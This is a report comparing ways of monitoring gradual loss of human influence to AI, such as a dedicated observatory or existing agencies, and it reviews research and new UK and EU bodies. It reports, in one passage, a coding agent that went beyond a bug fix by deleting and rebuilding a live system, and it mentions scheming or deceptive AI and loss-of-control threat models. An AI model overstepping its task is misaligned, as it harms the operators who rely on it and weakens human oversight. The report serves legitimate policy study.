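# Monitoring human influence over AI-run systems: one dedicated observatory or many existing agencies

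## What would be monitored, and the arrangements compared

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence through many small handovers to AI, each sensible on its own, without a sudden takeover. Human influence means people's practical ability to shape, contest and reverse what the economy, the state and culture do. For example, a company might let AI choose its suppliers because the AI chooses well, a ministry might let AI draft regulations, and readers might let AI select their news and later write it. Any one of these handovers may be an improvement, but the worry is about their combined effect on human influence.

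Detecting such a loss of influence would require measuring it year after year, across fields that separate agencies now monitor. Governments could give the task to one new body, divide it among existing statisticians, regulators, auditors and international organisations, or choose something in between. Researchers have started to propose institutions for this, and a few new bodies already track some of AI's effects. The best arrangement depends a good deal on what there is to measure, which depends on how the loss would happen.

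### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues made the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). A shorter version, *Position*, followed at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July. By October 2026 the idea had reached general news audiences through CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*.

The argument starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, buying, striking and boycotting. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, which keeps them roughly in line with what people want even when nobody is steering. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence accounts for most of the alignment, but that it is easy to overlook because no one has ever seen a society without it.

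The economy depends on people as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP, and pay for labour had stayed near 60% of GDP for over a century when Kulveit and colleagues wrote. Firms make what people want because people have money, and people have money mostly because firms need their work. States need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, some of whom can refuse an order; even a dictatorship has to staff its police. The dependence is least obvious in culture, where Kulveit and colleagues treat recipes, beliefs and ideologies as variants that compete to spread. Until now every variant has needed human hosts, so an ideology that ruined its hosts tended to disappear with them.

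AI could take people's place in all three. A firm that insists on human judgement at every step will lose to a quicker rival, and a state that does so may fall behind its neighbours. This can happen without anyone intending it and without AI systems seeking power. Gradual disempowerment is therefore a structural risk, one that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions rather than from a single accident or misuse. A register of AI accidents could fill up for years without recording it.

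The main historical evidence comes from rentier states, which live off oil or similar revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Their governments tend to be more independent of the people they rule. The comparison with AI is loose. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions built while the state still needs its citizens may outlast that need. But oil states still rely on human police and officials, and AI could remove that reliance too. Rentier states therefore provide some evidence about the direction of the effect, but very little about its size or speed.

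Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why people might not notice that they were losing influence. First, people could grow richer in absolute terms while their share of economic decisions shrank, and GDP growth would look excellent throughout. Second, a repair in one system can weaken human influence over another. Suppose AI takes most jobs and the state supports everyone from taxes on AI profits. Judged by income statistics alone, this would look like a success because incomes would hold up, but the government would no longer rely on tax revenue from the citizens it supports.

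### The indicators

An indicator is a regularly published measure that people take as a sign of something they cannot measure directly. The National Academies, the US scientific advisory bodies, compare indicators to prices and weather reports, but say they track slower, larger-scale change. Sometimes one number is enough. Before adopting a common currency, European governments agreed limits on their budget deficits as a fraction of GDP, and everyone watched that fraction. Sustainable development is too complex for a single number, and human influence is at least as complex, so Kulveit and colleagues propose a set of measures.

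For the economy, they keep the labour share of GDP and add an AI share, separate from both labour and capital. They would also track the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, and how wealth is divided between AI-heavy and human-centred industries. Of these, only the labour share is a standard statistic. National accounts split income between workers and owners, so anything an AI system earns counts as profit for the firm that runs it. To measure an AI share, statisticians would have to divide up profits in a way that company accounts do not.

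The cultural measures include the share of widely consumed content created mainly by people rather than AI, the number and depth of personal relationships between people and AI systems, and changes in how ideas spread between people. Kulveit and colleagues also want tests of how well the leading models can move people emotionally, write persuasively or invent ideologies, and closer monitoring of how deployed systems affect their users. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the loss of influence begins in culture, which forms the values people use to govern everything else, and would therefore put these measures first. If so, cultural indicators would move earliest and a monitor should weight them heavily. The evidence is thin, though. The essay cites only one source, from 2014, for its claim that recommendation algorithms have already shifted elections.

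For the state, the proposed measures are the complexity of legislation (as a stand-in for whether people can understand it), the role of AI in legal processes, policy-making and the security forces, and how far traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. Albania shows why AI's role could be hard to measure. Its government has appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister. *Gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, a forum digest, reports that Diella began as a chatbot for online public services, and that the hope is to gradually give it more responsibility for public procurement. A count of AI ministers would rise from zero to one on the day of the appointment, but influence would shift later, as officials stopped overruling the system on individual contracts.

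Kulveit and colleagues also call for tracking how change in one system affects the others, which no list of separate measures does. They suggest looking for early-warning signs of feedback loops and analysing AI's role in channels, such as lobbying, that turn one kind of power into another. For example, a statistics office might record a slow fall in the wage share, a tax authority growing receipts from a handful of AI firms, and a lobbying register more meetings between those firms and ministers. Each office could reasonably consider its own trend unremarkable, but together the trends would look like the feedback loop in the argument. A coordination gap is something that goes unseen or unreported in this way, because it falls between agencies or shows only when someone combines their data.

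Combining data can produce spurious connections. Fifteen indicators make 105 pairs, and if a statistical test wrongly flags one unrelated pair in twenty, an analyst who tests them all should expect about five false results per round. Whoever combines the findings therefore also needs some theory of which links to look for, and enough knowledge of each field to reject the spurious ones.

### Why unemployment is easier to measure

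Statisticians broadly agree that unemployed people are those who have no work, are available for it and have recently looked. Interviewers can ask people about this, and nearly everybody agrees that a rise in unemployment is bad. Human influence has no such agreed definition, cannot be measured by simply asking people, and lacks similar agreement about which changes are bad. Kulveit and colleagues concede that there is often no external reference point for judging how well a society serves its people. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a forum essay on their paper, argues that their framework presumes institutions served people well enough before AI for their corrective mechanisms to work, and that if this estimate is wrong, everything built on it needs to be re-examined.

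A monitor could avoid part of the problem by measuring change from a chosen year instead of distance from an ideal, but it would still have to decide whose influence to measure. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper points out that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group may be in control of a situation in which another has lost it. *Human empowerment in an AI society* similarly separates three patterns: power can concentrate in a few hands, everyone can lose it at once (as in an arms race that no country wants), or human ideas and values can lose their part in shaping the future. A national average could stay flat even when power had become highly concentrated.

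*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong human influence, and states that choosing which influence counts is a value judgement. It also distinguishes losing influence from having no realistic way to restore it, and counts disempowerment as permanent only when both are true. The proposed indicators mostly miss this distinction. One country might delegate a great deal but keep the staff and legal powers to take it all back, while another delegates less but lets its staff and powers decline. The second country would be in more danger, even though it would score better on nearly every indicator above.

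It is also hard to tell useful assistance from displacement, a problem Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question. Figures for AI adoption do not settle it. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026) cites OECD data showing that 20.2% of firms used AI in 2025, up from 8.7% two years earlier, but, as *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* observes, programmers who write all their code with AI have not necessarily lost anything important. The loss of a skill is also weak evidence of displacement. Most people can no longer navigate by the stars, but with satellite navigation they are not obviously less able to go where they want.

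Counting who signs off fails in the opposite direction. The World Economic Forum article describes a recruiter who approves a shortlist that software has already ranked and filtered, which on paper is a human decision. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) applies the distinction economists make between formal and real authority. It proposes checking whether front-line workers can act on an AI recommendation themselves and whether the firm has a procedure for when a human and the AI disagree. Even real authority can decay. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI systems wears down the skills overseers need. An organisation chart could therefore show a human approving every step for years while the checking got steadily worse. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (2026) concludes that the effects on skill and control show up only when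 someone observes the same workplaces repeatedly.

Better instruments exist, but they cost more per answer. Development researchers have long asked households who makes which decisions, from healthcare to large purchases. *Concepts and Measures of Agency Empowerment and Related Issues* (2022) describes how widely they use this question and warns of its inherent limits. For workplaces, *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests inserting deliberate errors among AI decisions and counting how many the human reviewer catches. This seems the most promising of these ideas because it measures the reviewing itself. A reply to the post notes that planted errors tend to be the kinds people already expect, and that they reveal nothing about an institution that finds a failure but keeps quiet about it for fear of liability.

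The largest measurement so far concerns individuals. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude, looking for those that could distort a user's picture of reality or in which the user handed over moral judgements or value-laden decisions. The most common severe category, potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who submitted ratings might explain the increase.

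Users in this study gave the troubling conversations higher approval than average, so a satisfaction survey would have been misleading. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and used the company's own data. For privacy reasons, even they could analyse only single conversations and could not follow a person over time, and an outside body would start with less data than they had.

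Publishing an indicator also changes how people behave. *Human empowerment in an AI society* cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The fraction of corporate decisions made by AI seems especially easy to manipulate, since a firm could quickly lower it by having an employee click "approve" on the AI's decisions.

### Five steps and four arrangements

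Monitoring has five steps. First, someone has to define what counts, for instance when a decision is "primarily" an AI system's. Second, someone collects the data, through surveys, company returns, tax records or tests of reviewers. Third, someone links the data, so that a firm in the tax file can be matched to the same firm in the lobbying register. This often requires a legal gateway, a provision in law that permits one body to pass confidential data to another for a stated purpose. Fourth, someone interprets the data and judges whether a change is help or displacement. Last, someone publishes a finding under their own name.

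Failure at any step can undermine the rest. Chin and colleagues list ways the sensing part of a control system can fail, including biased data, data too coarse to show the problem and indicators that lag behind events. Lag is a particular danger here. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control of military systems may decrease too subtly for anyone to notice before the authority is gone.

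The steps can be shared out in four ways, from least to most centralized. The first two are forms of dispersed monitoring, in which existing agencies each cover their own field, either with no lead agency or with one. In a hub and network, a small central body sets definitions and writes the joint report, while national or sectoral bodies supply the data. A dedicated observatory is a single body whose main duty is to measure and report on human influence, and it has no power to regulate.

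| Arrangement | Who defines | Who collects | Who links the data | Who interprets and publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersed, no lead | Each agency, for its own field | Each agency | Nobody, unless agencies strike a deal | Each agency, separately |
| Dispersed, lead agency | Each agency; the lead suggests common terms | Each agency | The lead, with whatever the others send | Each agency; the lead adds a summary |
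| Hub and network | The hub | National or sectoral bodies, to the hub's definitions | The hub | The hub, in a joint report |
| Dedicated observatory | The observatory | The observatory, with its own surveys and other bodies' records | The observatory | The observatory |

The four arrangements collect data in more similar ways than their labels suggest. Tax records will stay with the tax authority under all of them, and no observatory is likely to run its own census. The arrangements differ most in who, if anyone, has the duty to link and interpret the data.

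Seven criteria bear on the choice. Coverage is how much of the economy, the state and culture anyone monitors, including the connections between them. The chance of detection is the probability that the arrangement notices a real loss of human influence while people can still reverse it. This has to be weighed together with false alarms, because people would stop listening to a monitor that announced a crisis every year, even though it would also announce the real one. Cost includes budgets and the hours that firms and agencies spend answering questions. Expertise is whether the people who interpret a figure know the field it came from; a labour economist, for example, would be little help in interpreting a measure of how complex statutes are.

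Accountability concerns who can question the monitor, above all about whose influence it chooses to count. Survival, the last criterion, is whether the monitoring continues for long enough and with stable definitions. With no outside reference point, the monitor's figures can be compared only with its own earlier ones, so a break in the series does more damage here than it would to unemployment statistics. Survival is also a concern because, if governments do come to need their citizens less, they will have less reason to pay for a yearly report on how much influence those citizens have left.

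## What researchers on structural AI risk have proposed

None of the works discussed here proposes an observatory of human influence. Kulveit and colleagues come closest. They sort possible responses to gradual disempowerment into four kinds and put measurement first, but do not say who should do it. The other three are limits on AI's influence, better ways for people to exert their own, and research into how a whole society of people and AI systems could keep serving human interests. Other researchers have designed monitors for related problems, such as AI systems that escape human control, and parts of those designs would also work for monitoring human influence.

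### Why structural risk needs someone to go looking

In 2019 analysts mostly divided AI's possible harms into misuse, where someone intends the harm, and accidents, where a system fails. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) added a third perspective, which they called structural because it concerns the conditions under which people act. These include whether a technology creates new trade-offs between private gain and public harm, or makes a competition look more like winner-take-all. A summary of the article by the research institute GovAI gives nuclear deterrence as a case that is neither misuse nor an accident. If AI made it easier to find an enemy's missile submarines, each side would have more reason to strike early in a crisis, even if nobody had misused the technology and every system worked as designed.

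*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post written with the policy researcher Jess Whittlestone, repeats the criticism that sorting risks into accidents and misuse leaves out a great deal. This matters for monitoring because an agency that waits for accident reports will probably never hear of a structural change. To detect one, somebody has to collect figures over time and look for trends.

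### Governments as the monitor

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argued that governments should measure AI themselves, as they already do with inflation and road traffic. Officials would ask each department what it needed to know about AI, find or build a way to measure it, and keep measuring to track changes. Universities and companies could do some of the work under contract, but government would set the objectives and keep the pooled datasets. Whittlestone and Clark expected this to produce figures that policymakers could use, civil servants with technical skills, and tools that government could apply to new questions.

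Whittlestone and Clark's main example is face recognition. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that several companies' systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types. A year later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested more than a hundred systems and found significant demographic disparities. Whittlestone and Clark want tests like these to run continuously. They also point out that Gender Shades built on a dataset and method that the institute had developed earlier, so public measurement had made the outside criticism possible. Face recognition is easier to test than human influence, though, because testers can check whether a system matched the right person, and no one has a comparable set of correct answers for human influence.

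Part of Whittlestone and Clark's proposal, which they call meta-monitoring, is to compare trends to see how they relate. This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues later asked for. For instance, a government might put money into defence if AI tools for attacking computer networks were improving much faster than tools for defending them. Whittlestone and Clark assign this work to "governments" without naming a department, so a coordination gap could reappear within a government. They also say that officials should see only what an ordinary customer could see. That would be enough to test a product, but would reveal little about how a company uses AI internally or how often its staff overrule the AI.

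Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of measurement, officials caught by surprise would write hurried laws, and the private sector would fund measurement that suited its own interests. The last prediction has come partly true. Sharma and McCain's study of Claude conversations came from Anthropic, where Clark worked when he made the prediction. The study's findings were not especially flattering to the company, so company research need not be self-serving, but Anthropic still decided what to study.

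Five years later, *The Closing Window* (2026) made much the same request. It asks governments to make developers report their systems' capabilities, any incidents and their stocks of hardware, and to protect employees who blow the whistle. Without such rules, it warns, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. These measures are meant to help governments decide when to restrain AI development, which is a narrower question than whether people are losing influence. A government could receive all these reports and still not know whether its own officials had stopped checking AI-drafted regulations.

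Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* that governments should link three kinds of information about AI models after their release, each held by different organisations. The company whose servers run a model can see how much each industry uses it. The company that builds an application on the model can see what people use it for. The effects of that use show up in incident reports, surveys and economic statistics.

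Their example of CV screening shows why. A regulator looking at one employer would see only that it uses a screening tool, which might seem unremarkable. Usage data could show that many employers rely on the same few tools, so an applicant whom one tool misjudges might be turned down across an industry. Someone could close this coordination gap with fairly little effort by counting how many employers use each system.

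Stein and colleagues also list figures that governments could start requesting, including AI use by industry and region, the purposes of users' requests, and how far applications let AI use tools such as a web browser. The industry figures would help researchers study human influence, because statisticians already publish wages and employment by industry and could compare them with AI use. Usage figures alone cannot show whether AI is helping workers or displacing them, but they would show where to conduct more expensive surveys.

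Some companies might provide these figures voluntarily. Britain's statistics office already receives aggregated data from payment companies. Voluntary reporting is flexible, but the most cooperative companies may supply most of the data, which would skew it. Compulsory reporting avoids this problem but usually requires legislation. Neither approach helps much with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because there is no large host to ask for figures when people run them on their own machines.

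Stein and colleagues cite other industries as evidence that such monitoring can work. The US Food and Drug Administration combines population-level data on medicines with observations from individual doctors, and can add warnings or withdraw a drug. Transport safety boards have sharply reduced deaths, though only in high-income countries. These precedents are more encouraging for monitoring AI products that injure people than for monitoring human influence, because injuries and crashes are easy to notice, while nobody files an incident report when a ministry stops overruling its software. The usage figures therefore seem easier to apply to human influence than the incident reports.

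A central government unit that already catalogues AI risks could, as an inexpensive first step, gather evidence of harm from public sources and later add incidents from each sector's regulators. In this report's terms, that is dispersed monitoring with a lead agency.

### Whether slow risks call for dispersed monitoring

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes the most direct argument about what to centralise. She separates decisive risks, in which one abrupt event such as a takeover by a superintelligent system causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a shock brings it down. Her example of accumulative risk is set in 2040. After years of manipulation, insecure devices, surveillance and job losses have weakened institutions, a cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer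 trust anyone resist efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

For decisive risks, she recommends central control similar to the nuclear non-proliferation regime, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and a coordinated emergency response. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share data about emerging patterns. The two would be tiers of one framework built on existing institutions.

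Her reasoning is based on how each kind of harm spreads. A decisive catastrophe has a single source and could quickly reach every part of society, so oversight has to be unified and fast. Accumulative harm starts in many places, from different AI systems, and spreads through particular clusters of institutions, where a body that knows the sector is better placed to notice it.

This is a good argument for having many agencies collect data, but a much weaker one for having them interpret it separately. Kasirzadeh argues that accumulative harms are dangerous because they interact, and a monitor that covers only one sector can't see the interaction. In her scenario, the regulators of energy, media and finance could share all their data and each could still treat its own problem as manageable. Sharing data makes it possible to assess the harms together, but it doesn't make anyone responsible for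 doing so.

Kasirzadeh describes a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate ways of thinking about AI risk leave blind spots where harm can build up unnoticed. She says the network would need some mechanism for detecting when accumulated disruptions approach a critical threshold, and compares this to financial regulators tracking systemic risk. That comparison supports having a central body, because after the 2008 crisis both the United States and the European Union created bodies to watch the financial system as a whole, since supervising banks one at a time had not been enough. Her detection mechanism might be a body of this kind, but she describes the framework in only a few paragraphs and does not say who would run the mechanism.

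Her division between kinds of risk would work better as a division between steps of monitoring, with sectoral bodies collecting the data on slow harms and a central body interpreting them together. In this hub-and-network arrangement, the hub would also need information from whoever oversees advanced AI development, since a jump in what models can do may be the best explanation for a fall in hiring some months later.

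Kasirzadeh's thresholds are harder to adapt. An accumulative catastrophe, as she defines it, ends in collapse, so a monitor can look for signs that society is becoming fragile. Gradual disempowerment can happen without a collapse, so a monitor looking for fragility might find nothing wrong. Kulveit and colleagues list as an open research question whether there are tipping points beyond which human influence is critically compromised. Until someone answers it, a monitor could report the direction and speed of change but would have no principled threshold for raising an alarm.

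Kasirzadeh considers the objection that nobody could track so many interacting effects. She replies that monitors who take the complexity seriously will know what to look for, such as compounding effects and early signs of instability. This is a reason to think the monitoring would be valuable if it worked, but it doesn't show that it can work. She grants that it needs significant development and that it is still an open question which early-warning signals to use.

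AI's effects on education, work and political radicalisation are diffuse, and researchers find each hard to study even separately. They have had some success with single effects. By analysing posts on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users, researchers found that talk of attachment and emotional dependence rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported the phenomenon. Tracing a chain of effects from users' attachments to their votes would be far harder.

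### A dedicated monitor built on public information

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed design for a new institution. Drawing on a review of investigative methods and interviews with 14 practitioners, it proposes a dedicated international body to detect AI systems operating outside human control. The body would have no regulatory powers and would leave emergency response to others. Governments, universities, civil society groups and individual investigators could all contribute findings.

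The design starts with open sources, such as company filings, public code repositories, incident databases and conversations with AI systems that users post online. It would add satellite images of data centres and data on energy use or financial activity. The most revealing records, including cloud providers' logs, are private, so state-backed AI safety institutes, some of which already test models for developers, would act as go-betweens. AI tools would first sift the public material, and human analysts would then judge what it meant.

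Some of the threats this body would look for resemble gradual disempowerment. Bollinger and colleagues describe one in which an AI agent legitimately deployed by an institution goes beyond its intended role. In December 2025, for example, an Amazon Web Services coding agent assigned a routine bug fix decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. An agent can also exceed its role without causing an outage, as operators who find it useful check it less and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give away. Bollinger and colleagues write that detecting this would require monitoring how people respond to the agent, which no existing technical framework covers.

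Of the twelve kinds of evidence the researchers rate, the closest match is procurement records, budgets and regulatory filings that show an institution drifting. They consider these easy to obtain and of medium value, which seems about right. A contract can show that a ministry bought an AI system, and a budget can show that it cut the team doing the same work. But finding out whether the remaining officials ever overrule the system requires access to the ministry.

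Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that, without legal powers, the body could not reach the most revealing data, and they doubt that cloud providers would volunteer it. They see regulation as the only realistic way to widen access in the long run. However, the body would be independent and could start early. It could begin without new legislation, mainly on philanthropic money, for around $50 million over the first two to three years, or roughly $17–25 million a year. A national statistics office, by contrast, can often compel answers but depends on the government whose conduct it would be measuring.

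The label "dedicated" also needs qualifying. Bollinger and colleagues conclude from their interviews that detection has to be spread across organisations, because skills and tools are scarce and unevenly distributed. One interviewee described the expert teams that detect deepfakes, on which many organisations depend, as "hanging on by a thread". The design still has a new body at its centre, which is compatible with spreading out detection if that body mostly sets standards, combines what others find and reports on it. In that case the design would be a hub and network, though the network would be unusually informal.

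The Loss of Control Observatory, run by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, already collects conversations that users have shared publicly and has documented hundreds of incidents. It looks for AI systems that scheme or deceive, so it would not record a system that did exactly what a ministry asked until nobody at the ministry could do the work.

### Several models and one synthesis

Even good data leave room for disagreement about what is happening. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed how to estimate risks from advanced AI. The participants were moving toward agreement that the field should expect to need several models. People can be more confident in a result when models with different assumptions give similar answers, and when the answers differ, comparing them shows which assumptions matter most.

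The same approach would suit human influence. One group might model a loss of influence that begins with wages and spreads to politics, while another might start with culture, as *Memetic Capture* does. If both predicted that governments would become less responsive to voters, the prediction would deserve more attention than if only one group had made it, though the agreement would count for less if both had used the same flawed survey.

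Jackson and colleagues concentrate on cyberattacks, weapons and some forms of loss of control. They set labour displacement aside, though they think some of their questions about method may apply there. Human influence is in one respect easier to study, because researchers can check a model of gradual change against next year's wage share or use of AI in courts, whereas they have no AI-enabled catastrophes to check a catastrophe model against. Accurate forecasts would still not confirm that the indicators measure influence.

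Workshop participants liked the idea of combining the models through a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses research from many independent groups and reports a common view. They also criticized the IPCC because its consensus process lets governments that prefer low risk estimates put pressure on it, and because its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. Jackson and colleagues expect an AI panel to face similar pressure from developers and from countries competing over AI.

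The two criticisms may have different causes. Political pressure can make a report cautious, but so can seeking wording that hundreds of scientists will accept. Protecting a panel from governments would solve only part of the problem. Publishing the full range of model results next to the agreed text would help with both, because readers could see what the consensus had left out.

The political difficulty would be worse for a panel on human influence. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, and a panel that followed this procedure would ask them to approve findings about how much say their own citizens still had. The panel would also have little material to assess. The IPCC assesses research that others have published, but most of the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues want do not yet exist, so a network of other organisations would first have to collect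 the data.

Workshop participants wanted a trusted third party, separate from government and industry, to handle information sharing. Their model was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA set up because companies hesitated to give data directly to regulators. NASA is a government agency, so the example is better support for separating the data collector from the regulator than for excluding government.

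Jackson and colleagues also describe a trade-off that any joint body would face. Broad participation makes the body more legitimate but gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. A small group of specialists can work faster but may struggle to win trust or obtain data.

### Who would collect and who would interpret

The proposals differ less over who should collect data than over who should put the results together.

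| Proposal | What it would watch | Who collects or models | Who puts the results together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark | AI capabilities and deployed systems | Government and its contractors | Government, with no department named |
| Stein and colleagues | AI in use and its effects | Companies, regulators and statisticians | Governments and AI safety institutes |
| Kasirzadeh | Advanced AI development, and harms in each sector | A central overseer and sectoral bodies | Unspecified for harms that cross sectors |
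| Bollinger and colleagues | AI systems outside human control | Many contributors, mainly from open sources | A dedicated international body |
| Jackson and colleagues | Catastrophic misuse and some loss of control | Independent modelling groups | One assessment body |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Human influence | Unspecified | Unspecified |

Only Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring human influence itself, and they don't say who should do either job, though their paper gives some hints about what the jobs would involve. They argue that limits on AI's influence are much less effective when only some countries adopt them, because the most powerful economies could end up being those where people have the least say. A monitor would therefore need figures that can be compared across countries, which separate national agencies rarely produce unless someone sets common definitions. They also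 want to know whether interventions work, which requires measurements from before an intervention begins that a monitor starting late could not recover.

Staffing would differ too. The other designs draw heavily on people who understand AI models, cybersecurity or formal risk analysis, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think the problem will need fields such as economics, political science, sociology and anthropology. Some of the investigators Bollinger and colleagues interviewed took a similar view of loss of control, which one called "not just a tech thing at all".

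None of these works tests one arrangement against another. Their arguments rest mostly on analogies with inflation statistics, drug safety, financial supervision, nuclear inspection and climate science. The analogies are useful because those fields have track records, including failures, so people can check whether the institutions performed as the proposals assume.

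## Bodies already set up to track the effects of AI

Governments have started to build monitors of AI's economic effects. The European Commission announced an AI Observatory in October 2025. In June 2026, Britain set up an AI Economics Institute and California released a tracker of AI-related job loss. Although none was designed to measure human influence, they are useful partial trials because their creators had to decide who would supply the data, interpret it and see the results.

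### Britain's AI Economics Institute

Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced the UK's AI Economics Institute in the annual Mais Lecture. AJ Bell's *Reeves tells AI entrepreneurs to come to UK amid new institute* reported that it would monitor AI's effects on productivity and jobs. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) describes a joint research organisation of the Treasury and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It is modelled on the AI Security Institute, a specialist unit inside government that recruits outside researchers and has some autonomy. The new institute also absorbed the science department's Future of Work Unit. Its chair is Simon Johnson, a Nobel prize-winning economist and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, with a director and a chief economist to run the work.

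The institute builds evidence, which includes finding and linking data, developing measures and running its own studies. It also builds models and scenarios that connect possible paths for AI to outcomes for the whole economy, but it does not set policy.

In these respects the institute resembles a dedicated observatory, but it sits inside two ministries and has committed only to releasing "selected analysis" where this supports open debate. Its prospectus, the UK government's *AI Economics Institute (AIEI)* (2026), promises regular indicators on dashboards for government departments and says the government's policy priorities will shape the research agenda. This is sensible for a unit that advises on retraining. But if the same unit measured how much influence citizens had over the government, the government could decide what it studied and withhold the results.

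The institute's research questions overlap with Kulveit and colleagues' economic indicators. It will study how AI changes the division of returns between capital and labour, how profits are spread across firms, and whether markets become more concentrated. Its scenarios will include the public finances, which bear on how far the state depends on taxing wages. It will also study how deeply firms have integrated AI into their operations, which is the closest the prospectus comes to the question of who makes the decisions. The prospectus contains no questions about elections, the media or personal relationships.

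The omission is most noticeable for the state. On 31 August 2026 ministers opened a competition for AI companies to supply public services, including systems that would support decision-making across the health service. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* also confirmed a plan to share the institute's evidence with other G7 countries, which could eventually lead to comparable figures on jobs and productivity. But the prospectus does not task the institute with finding out whether health workers can still question the systems that ministers buy.

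Neither founding paper gives the institute power to compel anyone to hand over data. The institute will "explore" with the tax authority and the Office for National Statistics which of their records researchers could use, and this will depend partly on legal gateways. It also inherited access to LinkedIn data on skills and labour market trends. For much of its other data, it relies on companies to share voluntarily.

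Thirty-seven employers, including BT, HSBC and Rolls-Royce, have signed the UK government's *AI Adoption Insights agreement* (2026), which commits them to sharing aggregated data on how they are adopting AI. They agreed to meet again after six months, which would be in December 2026. According to a note under the list of signatories, firms "remain in control of what they choose to provide".

The signatories are also far from representative of British employers. They include two business associations and several companies that sell AI services, such as Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Salesforce, but no supermarket, hospital or care home operator. A company that had replaced half a department with AI and regretted it would have little reason to volunteer that. The agreement could produce good case studies of how firms reorganise work around AI, but it would be a mistake to calculate a national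 rate from them.

Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a separate joint statement with the government. They promised to collaborate closely and share insights about AI use across the British economy, and the government was to form a working group with them by the end of June 2026. This is similar to what Stein and colleagues proposed, and data from four companies would give a fuller picture than data from one. However, the statement names no dataset that any company must provide, and it refers to building on what the companies already publish. As with Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, the companies would still decide what outsiders could measure, which also matters for the institute's independence.

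The institute's budget is unclear. On 24 October 2026 John Healey, by then chancellor, announced £10 million a year to lead Britain's work on understanding how AI will reshape jobs and industry. That description, in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), fits the institute well, but the passage about the money does not name a recipient. If the institute gets this money, it will have less than the $17–25 million a year that Bollinger and colleagues estimated for their international body. The same package included an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute. Still, the institute exists even though the chancellor who announced it has left office, which is a small point in favour of its survival.

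### The European AI Observatory

The European Commission announced its AI Observatory in the Apply AI Strategy, a plan to speed up AI use in important industries and the public sector. The Observatory is meant to provide indicators of AI's impact in each sector and track changes in the labour market. It will use statistics that member states and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, already publish, including how many businesses use AI. It will also use a method for measuring AI investment that the Commission developed with the OECD. The strategy's section on the Observatory mentions no new surveys and no power to demand data from companies. The Observatory's results will go to policymakers and the public.

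The sectors include the cultural and creative industries, as Covington's *European Commission Publishes Apply AI Strategy to Accelerate Sectoral AI Adoption* (2025) notes. The Observatory may therefore count how many publishers or film studios use AI. That count would help somewhat with Kulveit and colleagues' cultural indicators, but it cannot measure how much of what people read and watch comes from AI.

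By November 2026 the European Commission's news pages described the Observatory as "a new initiative to monitor and boost the uptake of AI", so it seems to have started work. But the two aims fit together badly. The Commission plans to propose an investment target based on the Observatory's monitoring, and under a strategy for spreading AI, a rise in the share of firms using it counts as progress. Kulveit and colleagues would treat a growing role for AI as a possible warning. The same data could serve both purposes, but staff whose job is to increase uptake have little reason to ask which decisions people have handed over to AI.

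The Commission has run a similar monitor, AI Watch, which was provided for in its 2018 plan for AI. *Discover the AI Watch* (AI-on-Demand Platform, 2021) describes it as tracking research capacity, national policies and the uptake of AI. The section of the new strategy that creates the Observatory does not mention AI Watch or specify whether the Observatory will continue its measurements. Starting the measurements again may do little harm to figures on investment, but it would do more harm to a measure of human influence.

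The European Economic and Social Committee, which represents employers, workers and civil society, welcomed the Observatory in its *Apply AI Strategy*, provided that the new arrangements were coherent and involved groups from across society. Without these conditions, the Commission would answer mostly to itself for what the Observatory measured.

### California's tracker of unemployment claims

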